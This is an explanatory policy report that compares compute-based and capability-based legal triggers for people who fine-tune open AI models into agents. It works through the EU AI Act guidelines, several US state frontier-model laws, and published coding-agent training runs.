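# Capability or Compute: What Should Trigger Legal Duties for People Who Fine-Tune Open AI Models into Agents

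## What is an agentic fine-tuner, and what is a trigger for obligations?

Agentic fine-tuning is further training that makes an existing AI model better at long, multi-step tasks with software tools, such as writing and testing a program or probing a computer network for weaknesses. Anyone with the skill and some rented computing power can fine-tune an open-weight model this way, because the public can download and change its trained parameters. Governments have begun to regulate the organisations that train the most powerful models, and some of the new rules extend to people who modify those models afterwards. Whether these rules apply to a modifier depends mostly on how much computing power they used. A rival approach would base the duties on what the modified model can do.

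### Training a downloaded model to repair bugs

Suppose a ten-person company that sells accounting software wants an AI system to fix its bugs. It downloads an existing model instead of training one from scratch. A language model is a file of numbers, often many billions of them, called weights or parameters, which determine what text the model produces for a given input. Another organisation, the upstream developer, produced those numbers by running a learning procedure over an enormous quantity of text. People in the field measure the computation in such a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual multiplications and additions that the chips perform.

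The downloaded file is the company's base model. Once the company has it, the upstream developer can hardly see or control what happens to it. With a closed model, customers go through the developer's own servers, so the developer can monitor their fine-tuning or cut off an account.

The company can begin by fine-tuning on examples. Its programmers have fixed several thousand bugs over the years, and each fix provides a bug report paired with the code change that solved the problem. Training on these pairs adjusts the weights in small steps so that, given a report, the model becomes more likely to produce the programmer's change. The model learns to imitate the programmers without trying its own fixes and finding out whether they work.

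Reinforcement learning supplies that part. The company turns each old bug into an exercise that a computer can grade. *SWE-World* (2026), a paper on training software agents, defines such an exercise by a code repository, the exact version of it that contained the bug, the bug report, and a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether a piece of code does what it should). The model gets a working copy of the code and some tools. It opens files, edits them, runs commands, reads the error messages and tries again until it submits a fix, which the environment then tests. In *SWE-Master* (2026), which describes training of this kind, the score is 1 if the fix passes every required test and 0 otherwise. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) used the same all-or-nothing score, with no credit for tidy formatting or a sensible approach.

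The training procedure then uses the score to adjust the weights. In a simple version, based on an algorithm named REINFORCE, the model attempts the same bug several times and the procedure compares each attempt's score with the average. If one attempt in four passes, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt scores 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. The procedure shifts the weights to make the steps of the successful attempt more probable, in proportion to 0.75, and the steps of each failure less probable, in proportion to 0.25. Over thousands of bugs, the model comes to favour sequences of actions that tend to end in passing tests, including some that no programmer at the company demonstrated.

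Early in the *SWE-Master* training, the agent sometimes kept rewriting its own tests without ever submitting a fix, so it scored zero however much progress it had made. Average scores fell until training collapsed, and the researchers had to add a mechanism that forced the agent to submit. Running the training environments can also be a burden. *Kimi-Dev* relied on infrastructure that could run more than 10,000 of them at once, which is well beyond a ten-person company, though *SWE-World* replaced the real environments with models trained to predict their outputs.

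The company's bug-fixing model may also be better at finding security holes, because it has become good at navigating unfamiliar code and running commands. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, describes this as one way risk grows unintentionally, when an improvement made for a legitimate purpose also serves a harmful one. The study adds that modifiers can raise risk by weakening the upstream developer's safety features, sometimes by accident.

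### Changing only the prompt or the scaffold

The same company could instead improve the agent without changing the model's weights. It could write a better prompt (the instructions the model receives with each task) or improve the scaffold (the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act). The model file would stay identical to the one the company downloaded. Fine-tuning changes the file itself, so anyone who gets a copy also gets the improvement.

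Changing the scaffold can nonetheless improve an agent more than a round of training does. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports scores for one model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. With identical weights, the model fixed 41.9% of the bugs on average in one scaffold and 49.8% in another, a difference of 7.9 points. A stage of reinforcement learning on code repair then added 2.4 points in the weaker scaffold and 1.0 in the stronger.

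That is one model and one fairly light training stage, with 40 to 50 steps of 2,048 attempts each. Most of the bugs had no environment for running tests, so another AI model judged the repairs. Training against real tests might well have added more.

Still, the example shows why the distinction matters to lawmakers. A rule based on training computation would not cover a change of scaffold, since no training takes place. A rule based on measured capability has a different problem, because the same weights can fall on either side of a threshold depending on the scaffold the tester chose. Williams and colleagues call people who make either kind of change "downstream developers". A fine-tuner, in the narrower sense, changes the weights; European Union (EU) guidance uses the term "downstream modifier".

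### Who the fine-tuners are

Most of what outsiders know about fine-tuners comes from Hugging Face, the largest hub for publishing and downloading models. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies used the site in September 2026, and it hosted more than 3 million models, according to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which is buying Hugging Face (The Korea Times, *Nvidia to spend $13 bil. on Hugging Face*, 2026).

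Many of these models are derivatives. Some are full fine-tunes, and others are adapters, which are small sets of extra trained weights added to the original model. A quantization is a copy with its numbers rounded off so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and a merge blends the weights of two or more models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the links that Hugging Face records between models to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the site. The tree for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations were made directly from IBM's original. Only two of these eighteen, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own.

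More recent counts are broken down by model family. Hugging Face published a report on open models on 14 August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Constellation Research quotes the report's figures of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, which puts Meta at about 58,000 and the three together at roughly 290,000. Developers added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day through the first seven months of 2026.

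The number of Qwen derivatives depends on how one defines a derivative. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 for the Qwen family, and more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Alibaba also runs its own distribution site, which may explain part of the difference.

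None of these figures isolates agentic fine-tuning. They include many quantizations, which add no capability, and leave out unpublished models. The accounting company has good reason to keep its bug-fixer private, so the figures would not include it.

Williams and colleagues list individuals, academic researchers, start-ups, small and medium-sized firms and multinationals as fine-tuners, along with some who set out to increase risk. Hugging Face's spring report shows a similar range. Over 30% of the Fortune 500 had verified accounts on the site, while developers with no affiliation accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022.

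About half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular drew 49.6% of the total. A duty on every published derivative would therefore fall, about half the time, on a model that hardly anyone uses. Such a model can still be dangerous, since a single user could do serious harm with one that is good at breaking into networks.

Responsibility can also spread across several people who modify a model in turn. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models that had passed through two or more rounds of modification. Several people may each have made only small changes to such a model.

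### Trigger, duty and sanction

A rule for fine-tuners has three parts, which arguments about such rules often fail to separate. The trigger is the condition that brings a person or a model within the rule. The duty is what that person must do, and the sanction is the consequence of not doing it, such as a fine or an order to withdraw the model. "Anyone who uses more than a set amount of computation to modify a model must register with the regulator or pay a fine" contains all three, and a critic could reasonably accept any two and reject the third.

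Williams and colleagues set out the duties that lawmakers might choose from. The usual ones are these:

- Registration: the fine-tuner tells an authority who it is and which model it is modifying.
- Documentation: the fine-tuner keeps the model's technical description up to date, adding for instance what data it trained on.
- Testing: the fine-tuner evaluates the modified model for dangerous capabilities, or shows that the upstream developer's case for its safety still holds.
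- Safeguards: the fine-tuner restores or adds protections, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, where the modification has weakened them.
- Incident reporting: the fine-tuner informs the authority or the upstream developer when the modified model causes or contributes to a safety incident.

Some of these duties are much more demanding than others. Even documentation, among the lightest, would be more than many people do now. Laufer and colleagues found a model card, the standard descriptive page, for only 67% of models on Hugging Face, and the cards tended to get shorter from one generation of a model family to the next. Testing for dangerous capabilities takes expertise that a hobbyist is unlikely to have.

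A trigger that would be far too broad for a testing duty might be acceptable for registration. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could use light duties to learn who the fine-tuners are before anyone decides whether heavier duties make sense.

EU law already separates what triggers a duty from how far the duty extends. The EU's guidance sets the trigger at one third of the computation used to train the base model. Recital 109 of the EU's AI Act limits the duty to the modification itself, so a fine-tuner adds to the existing documentation and need not rewrite it. Someone who thinks the burden on small firms is too heavy could therefore argue for a lighter duty without changing the trigger.

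### Four tests of a good trigger

Williams and colleagues say the criterion that decides who is covered should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, difficult to game, and not overly inclusive. Some of the possible criteria they list fail one of these tests. The number of employees is easy to count but a poor proxy for risk, because a team of two can produce a dangerous model. A threshold based on the amount of fine-tuning data is open to gaming, because a fine-tuner can stop just short of it. A rule that covered everyone who had fine-tuned a model would be simple to apply but would include a huge number of harmless projects.

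Compute is easy to measure, because a fine-tuner can usually estimate it from the number of chips it used and how long they ran. But capability is the better proxy for risk, because the harm a model can cause depends on what it can do and only loosely on how much training it took to develop those abilities.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) describe much the same trade-off in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on when a modified model has changed enough to count as a new one. One can test the modified model extensively and compare its behaviour with the original's, or rely on proxies such as computation and data, which is generally faster and cheaper. A proxy is useful only if it predicts the change in behaviour, and they call for experiments to find out whether it does. They knew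 of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might shift a model's behaviour, and doubted that one would arrive soon.

The accounting company can work out before training whether its run will cross a compute threshold, although Williams and colleagues caution that some fine-tuners will struggle to calculate their compute accurately. To learn whether the bug-fixer crosses a capability threshold, the company has to train the model and then test it.

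## Which laws already reach people who modify someone else's model?

The European Union has a rule specifically for fine-tuners. California, New York and Illinois do not, but their laws on the most advanced models count fine-tuning towards the computing threshold. Under the usual reading of all four sets of rules, the accounting company with its bug-fixing model would have no duties as a model developer.

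### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the person or organisation that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A model is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. That is hard to check directly, so under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

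Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below that figure.

The Act has no test for when somebody who modifies a model becomes its provider, so the Commission supplied one in section 3.2 of the guidelines:

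1. The modifier must be separate from the upstream developer and not acting on its behalf. If the upstream developer hires a contractor to fine-tune its model, the result is still the upstream developer's model.
2. The modification must lead to a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This is the legal test.
3. The indicative sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.
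4. A fine-tuner who cannot be expected to know the original figure, and cannot estimate it, uses a fixed number instead. This is a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces these parts of the Act and has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

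Because computation is only an indication, a short training run that made a model much better at breaking into networks could in principle turn the fine-tuner into a provider. On its questions-and-answers page about the guidelines, however, the European Commission writes that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation. A small company would reasonably conclude that it would not become a provider below that threshold. It would probably be right in practice, though the Commission also says on the same page that each case needs its own assessment.

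The Commission chose a third because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. It offers no experiment to support this, and Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no way to calculate such an effect in advance. The Commission also acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls primarily forward-looking.

### What a third of the original computation amounts to

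For the common type of large language model, the European Commission approximates training computation as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training text. Training a large model therefore takes more computation than training a small one on the same text, and the Commission made the threshold relative so that it would treat the two alike. Since ordinary fine-tuning leaves P unchanged, the rule roughly depends on whether the fine-tuner trained on more than a third as many tokens as the upstream developer did.

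Suppose the accounting company's base model has 30 billion parameters and its original developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That training took about 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The company's model then makes 100,000 attempts at repairing bugs, about as many as in the reinforcement-learning stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. If each attempt is 20,000 tokens long, the company trains on 2 billion tokens, which takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10⁹) = 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. It would need 2,500 times as much training to reach the threshold.

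If the upstream developer had not published its computation or token count, the company might have to use the fixed figure of a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is 1/27 of the true threshold in this example, but still about 90 times what the company used. The fixed figures are based on a model that only just qualifies for its class, so fine-tuners nearly always face a stricter threshold when the upstream developer doesn't publish this information.

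A fine-tuner can also estimate compute from machine time. Under the guidelines, this means multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation (the average share of peak speed they achieved). The Commission puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, at 989 trillion FLOP per second, or roughly 10¹⁵. At that speed, a third of 10²³ FLOP takes 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds on one chip, or roughly 9,300 GPU-hours. A third of 10²⁵ FLOP takes roughly 930,000 GPU-hours.

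In practice, chips run well below their peak because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples, which doubles the figures to about 18,500 and 1.85 million GPU-hours. A server with eight H100s would need about 96 days to reach the lower figure, and a cluster of a thousand would need about 77 days to reach the higher one. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, the runs would cost about $56,000 and $5.6 million. The accounting company's run would take about 200 GPU-hours.

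Agentic training may use less than 50% of its chips' capacity, since they can sit idle while the environment runs tests. At 25% utilisation, reaching the lower threshold takes about 37,000 GPU-hours. The fine-tuner pays for the idle time, but that time does not count towards the threshold because the guidelines count the operations the chips perform, not rental hours.

The relative threshold leaves the most room to people who start from the strongest models. One model in the Commission's annex has 1.5 billion parameters and took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Somebody who used 10²³ FLOP to modify it would be well over a third and would presumably become a provider. Somebody who used the same amount on a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would be at 1%, but would probably end up with the more dangerous model, since it started out far more capable. Treating large and small models equally makes sense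 if the concern is how much new data went into a model, but it is awkward if the concern is risk.

### Do practice attempts and synthetic data count?

Reinforcement learning uses computation to generate the model's attempts and then to update its weights. Whether the computation for generating attempts counts towards the threshold depends on the class of the base model. The European Commission does not mention reinforcement-learning attempts by name.

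For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only the computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". Read literally, this includes the update step but not the generation of attempts. For models with systemic risk, they count cumulative computation, which is all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes generating synthetic data (training text that a model wrote) that is not publicly accessible. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the computation for all 100. An attempt at fixing a bug is also text that a model generates for its own training, so it probably counts in the same way, but this is an inference, and the Commission could easily clarify the point.

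Counting the computation used to generate attempts makes a modest difference when the procedure trains on every attempt. Generating a token takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so the accounting company's total would rise from 3.6 × 10²⁰ to about 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the company trained on only one attempt in ten, as in the Commission's example, including the computation for generating all ten would bring the total to more than four times that of the training step alone.

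Fine-tuners may leave out the computation used to train auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores attempts. This exclusion would seem to cover the learned simulators that *SWE-World* used in place of real software environments. The guidelines also exclude computation spent on safety testing, on experiments whose results the developer discards, and on training a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. They have no specific rule on running an AI judge to grade attempts, as *Nemotron-Cascade 2* did, but that computation probably counts under the general rule for cumulative computation.

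Because of that exclusion for parent models, a company could make a small model more skilled by training it on examples from a far more capable one, and none of the computation that produced the stronger model would count.

### The duties of a fine-tuner above the threshold

A fine-tuner who becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to businesses that build the model into their products. The fine-tuner must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

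Recital 109, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, limits these duties to the modification, so the copyright policy and training summary cover only the data that the fine-tuner added. A fine-tuner that releases the model for free under a genuinely open licence, with the weights and usage information public, is exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

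These duties apply only to models on the EU market. Uploading a model to a hub such as Hugging Face as part of a commercial activity counts as placing it on that market, even if the download is free. The European Commission also counts internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, so a private model can still be covered. The accounting company uses its model to repair software that it sells, so it could not safely assume that keeping the model private exempts it.

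The duties are much heavier if the base model has systemic risk. The guidelines presume that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, and the fine-tuner must:

- notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest;
- evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
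- protect the model and the machines it runs on against cyberattack.

Open models are not exempt. The guidelines explain how recital 109 narrows the documentation and copyright duties but contain no similar passage on systemic risk, so it is unclear whether a fine-tuner could assess only the risk it added.

The fine-tuner can contest the classification by sending the Commission benchmark results and other evidence that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, but it bears the burden of proof. Low measured capability can therefore release a provider from duties that computation triggered. Good safeguards are not enough, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none.

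A fine-tuner can also turn an ordinary model into a systemic-risk model. Cumulative computation includes the computation used to train the existing weights, so adding 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a base model that took 8 × 10²⁴ gives 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines for breaching them. It can also request information, evaluate models itself and have a model recalled from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so for a ten-person company the maximum is €15 million. In May 2026 the Commission's web page for the guidelines still had the July 2025 text, which the Commission has promised to review as the technology and the market change.

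### Who is responsible below the threshold

Most fine-tuners are below the threshold and so are not providers, which leaves the upstream developer as the only provider in the chain. The European Commission justifies duties on large modifiers partly by arguing that the upstream developer cannot reasonably foresee how such big changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that it can foresee the effects of smaller changes. An upstream developer could get some idea of those effects by fine-tuning its own model for dangerous tasks before release, but it cannot test everything that thousands of strangers might do with the weights or recall the copies they have already downloaded.

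The gap is wider for an ordinary base model, like the accounting company's. Its upstream developer has documentation and copyright duties but no duty under this part of the Act to test for dangerous capabilities. If the bug-fixer turned out to be good at breaking into networks, neither the upstream developer nor the company would have been required to find out. The company might have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems if it sold a product built on the model, and a victim might be able to sue, but neither would replace a test before release.

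Moving the threshold would not by itself solve the problem of several people modifying a model in turn, because Section 3.2 of the guidelines contains no instruction for adding up their computation. If five fine-tuners each used a tenth of the computation that went into the original model, together they would have used half of that amount, yet arguably none of them would be a provider.

### The state laws in America

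California, New York and Illinois have passed closely matching laws on "frontier" models. The first was California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Under that law, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, a frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding model. The law firm Cooley notes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that a developer could therefore cross the threshold through training done after the main run.

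Under this count, a derivative of a 10²⁶-FLOP base model is also a frontier model, even if the fine-tuner added little computation. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", which California defines as a person who has used, or intends to use, at least that much computing power to train the model. The natural reading is that fine-tuners are covered only if their own computation exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. A state attorney general could try to argue that the fine-tuner inherits the computation of the original run, since the definition of a frontier model includes it, but the words "the person has used" make that argument hard to win.

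At 50% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 56 million GPU-hours on H100s. This is about 30 times the EU's higher fixed figure and nearly 280,000 times what the accounting company used.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, copies California's definitions almost word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in its engrossed version, defines a frontier developer as somebody who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition. It omits California's phrase about what the person has used, which leaves slightly more room to argue that the original training run counts against a fine-tuner. The legislature probably did not intend this, since the bill otherwise closely follows the California and New York laws, and the final Act may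 differ.

All three states reserve their heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer", a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue test applies in addition to the compute test, so a wealthy bank that fine-tuned a model with modest computation would be outside the laws, just like the accounting company.

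| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Main duties of large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | The same as California, plus a disclosure statement, a fee and a yearly independent audit |
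| Civil penalties | Attorney General enforces | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation, for large frontier developers only | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* are the sources for the Illinois dates and penalties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* is the source for New York's start date.

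Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. In New York they must publish a short report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The section on civil penalties applies only to large frontier developers, so a start-up that managed to use 10²⁶ FLOP would face no fine under that section for neglecting these duties.

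A small developer who fine-tunes a model into an agent could plausibly make some of the harms these laws are meant to prevent more likely. In the New York State Senate's text, "catastrophic risk" includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if it contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage. Better performance on long tasks with software tools would help make such an attack possible. The definition of the risk thus depends on what a model does, while the trigger depends on how much computation the developer used and, for the main duties, its revenue.

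If somebody caused such an incident with a fine-tuned derivative, it is not clear who would have to report it. New York requires a frontier developer to report incidents involving "its frontier models", but the definitions don't specify whether a copy modified by someone else still counts as the upstream developer's model.

### Earlier attempts to cover derivatives

The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered one kind of derivative model, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It applied to models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model with the help of a larger one or its outputs, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. This provision would have had little effect on small fine-tuners, because the law applied only to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computation in total.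 The amendment that the governor signed in March 2026 removed the distillation provision and the cost tests.

California had gone further in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning, above which anyone who modified a covered model would have become responsible for a new one. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers of especially advanced systems would have had to conduct risk assessments under the oversight of a new Frontier Model Division. These requirements were much heavier than those SB 53 places on most developers. But because the trigger was still compute, a fine-tuner below the threshold would have been exempt whatever its model could do.

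The 10²⁶ figure is open to revision. Michelle Lopes Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that President Biden's administration first used it in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had crossed it. She cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She also notes that developers can derive a capable model from an existing one with little computation, so two equally capable models may fall under different rules. A draft bill in the House of Representatives would nevertheless adopt the same definition.

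California's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027, and each year after, whether to update the statute's definitions. It must aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they start training, and that outsiders can verify. The first two aims favour a compute trigger, since nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists. For open-weight models, the third favours a capability trigger, because anybody can download a published derivative and test it, but usually only the fine-tuner knows how much computation went into it.

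## How much capability can a small fine-tuning run add?

A compute trigger works for fine-tuners only if a run that uses little computation also adds little capability. The European Commission made a similar assumption when it set its threshold at a third of the base model's computation. Researchers have published enough training runs to test the assumption, at least for software repair, where most teams use the same benchmarks and some disclose their budgets.

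### Converting a gain into compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its original training. Fine-tuning is one of them. Others need no training at all, such as better prompts, scaffolds, and software that generates many answers and picks the best. These techniques raise scores on different benchmarks, and ten points on a maths test may be a much bigger improvement than ten points on a general-knowledge quiz. The study therefore converts each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

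1. Measure the benchmark score of a model whose training took C FLOP.
2. Apply the technique and measure the score again.
3. Estimate the computation, C′, that the developer would have needed to reach the higher score through ordinary training, without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the technique improved the score as much as five times the original training computation would have.

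Toolformer, a 2023 model, is a base model of about 6 billion parameters fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and several other tools. The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 0.1% of the 1.5 × 10²² FLOP used to train the base model. On tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates, Toolformer outscored OpenAI's GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the compute-equivalent gain on those tests was more than 20. Toolformer hardly improved on translation, even though it could call a translation system, so the gain there was 1, meaning no gain.

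Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The most compute-intensive fine-tuning on their list used a carefully cleaned collection of scientific text and took about 10%, still well under a third.

Suppose a base model took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a fine-tuner uses another 1% of that compute on a technique with a gain of 5. On the tasks the technique helps with, the result performs like a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its official compute count would be 4.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

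These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often had to compare models that differed in more than the technique, so they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark is usually worth less than five times the training computation, because more training helps with nearly everything, while most techniques help with only a few tasks. For example, fine-tuning a model to follow instructions produced a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. The gains from step-by-step prompting were smaller when they repeated their estimates with newer models.

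Most of the tests also used short questions. An agent that repairs software has to work through an unfamiliar code repository for dozens of steps, so runs that trained models to do this are better evidence.

### Small runs on open coding models

DeepSWE-Preview is a coding agent built on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. According to Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), the developers trained the agent using only reinforcement learning, on about 4,500 real programming problems. They excluded problems from the code repositories that appear in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. After 200 training steps, the share of SWE-bench Verified bugs the model fixed in a single attempt had risen from 23% to 42%.

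The run took 64 H100 chips six days, or 9,216 GPU-hours. At the illustrative $3 per GPU-hour used earlier, it would cost about $28,000. At the Commission's assumed 50% utilisation, the chips performed about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. Even at peak speed for all six days, they would have performed 3.28 × 10²² FLOP, just under the fixed figure of 3.33 × 10²² that the EU applies when a fine-tuner cannot find out how much computation went into training an ordinary base model.

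Together AI does not say how much computation went into Qwen3-32B, so the run's share of it can only be estimated. If Alibaba trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, as in the earlier example of the accounting company, the original training took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the fine-tuning added 0.6%. The developers would have had to train for nearly 60 times as long to reach one third. The run would stay below one third even if Alibaba had used only 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 in 2020, because the fine-tuning would then have added about 28%.

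The developers reported this result themselves, and teams have little reason to publish failed runs. But the developers released their data, code and logs, so others can check the result. The amount of compute they used was fairly typical. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on training software agents with 14 billion parameters, reports runs of six to eight days on 64 A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

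A fine-tuner can spend less by avoiding the software environments. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to repair bugs without running any code. They scored each attempt by its textual similarity to a human programmer's fix. The model made 512 attempts of at most about 16,000 tokens in each of 1,600 steps. Generating the attempts and training on them would therefore have taken at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is about 0.1% of the original training, again assuming 15 trillion tokens for the base model.

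The resulting model fixed 41.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, almost the same share as DeepSWE. But Wei and colleagues generated 500 candidate fixes for each bug and submitted the highest-ranked one, while DeepSWE made one attempt. They report that their model did significantly better than the Llama model they started from.

Their other result matters more for regulation. Although their reinforcement learning used only software issues, the model also improved on five other kinds of task: writing single functions, using code libraries, reasoning about code, mathematics and general language understanding. A second version, fine-tuned on worked examples, got worse at these tasks on average. A regulator therefore cannot safely assume that reinforcement learning on one task improves only that task, and the fine-tuner may not know what else has changed.

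Other small runs have added much less. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model in runs of 168 to 401 GPU-hours, or about $500 to $1,200 at $3 an hour. On 397 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, the base model scored 57.2%. Training on ordinary practice tasks raised this to 60.2%, and training on tasks whose tests the researchers had checked for errors raised it to 62.6%. If the chips were about as fast as H100s and the base model had seen 15 trillion tokens, each run used less than 0.1% of the computation used to train the base model.

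*SWE-Master* falls between these results and DeepSWE's. Its reinforcement-learning stage raised a model with 4 billion parameters from 27.6% to 33.4% on SWE-bench Verified.

### Cursor's large run

In March 2026 the coding-software company Cursor released Composer 2, an agent built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor did not mention Kimi at first. After users noticed, Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model went into the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). If so, Cursor used about three times as much computation as Moonshot, or nine times the EU's one-third threshold.

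That ratio is Cursor's own claim, and the company had reason to emphasise its contribution because critics had just accused it of hiding someone else's. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives a slightly different version, in which a quarter of the "pretraining" came from Kimi. Both versions put Cursor far above one third. Moonshot's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, also describes Cursor's work as "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training" (RL is reinforcement learning). Because the EU counts cumulative computation, Composer 2 would also be above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk if Moonshot had used more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the original.

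Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company first trained Kimi K2.5 on a large body of text, mostly code, and then ran reinforcement learning on a wide range of programming tasks inside the same scaffold its customers use. On CursorBench, a private test Cursor built from its engineers' own coding sessions, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2%, so Cursor's run turned an open model into one competitive with the best closed models of the time.

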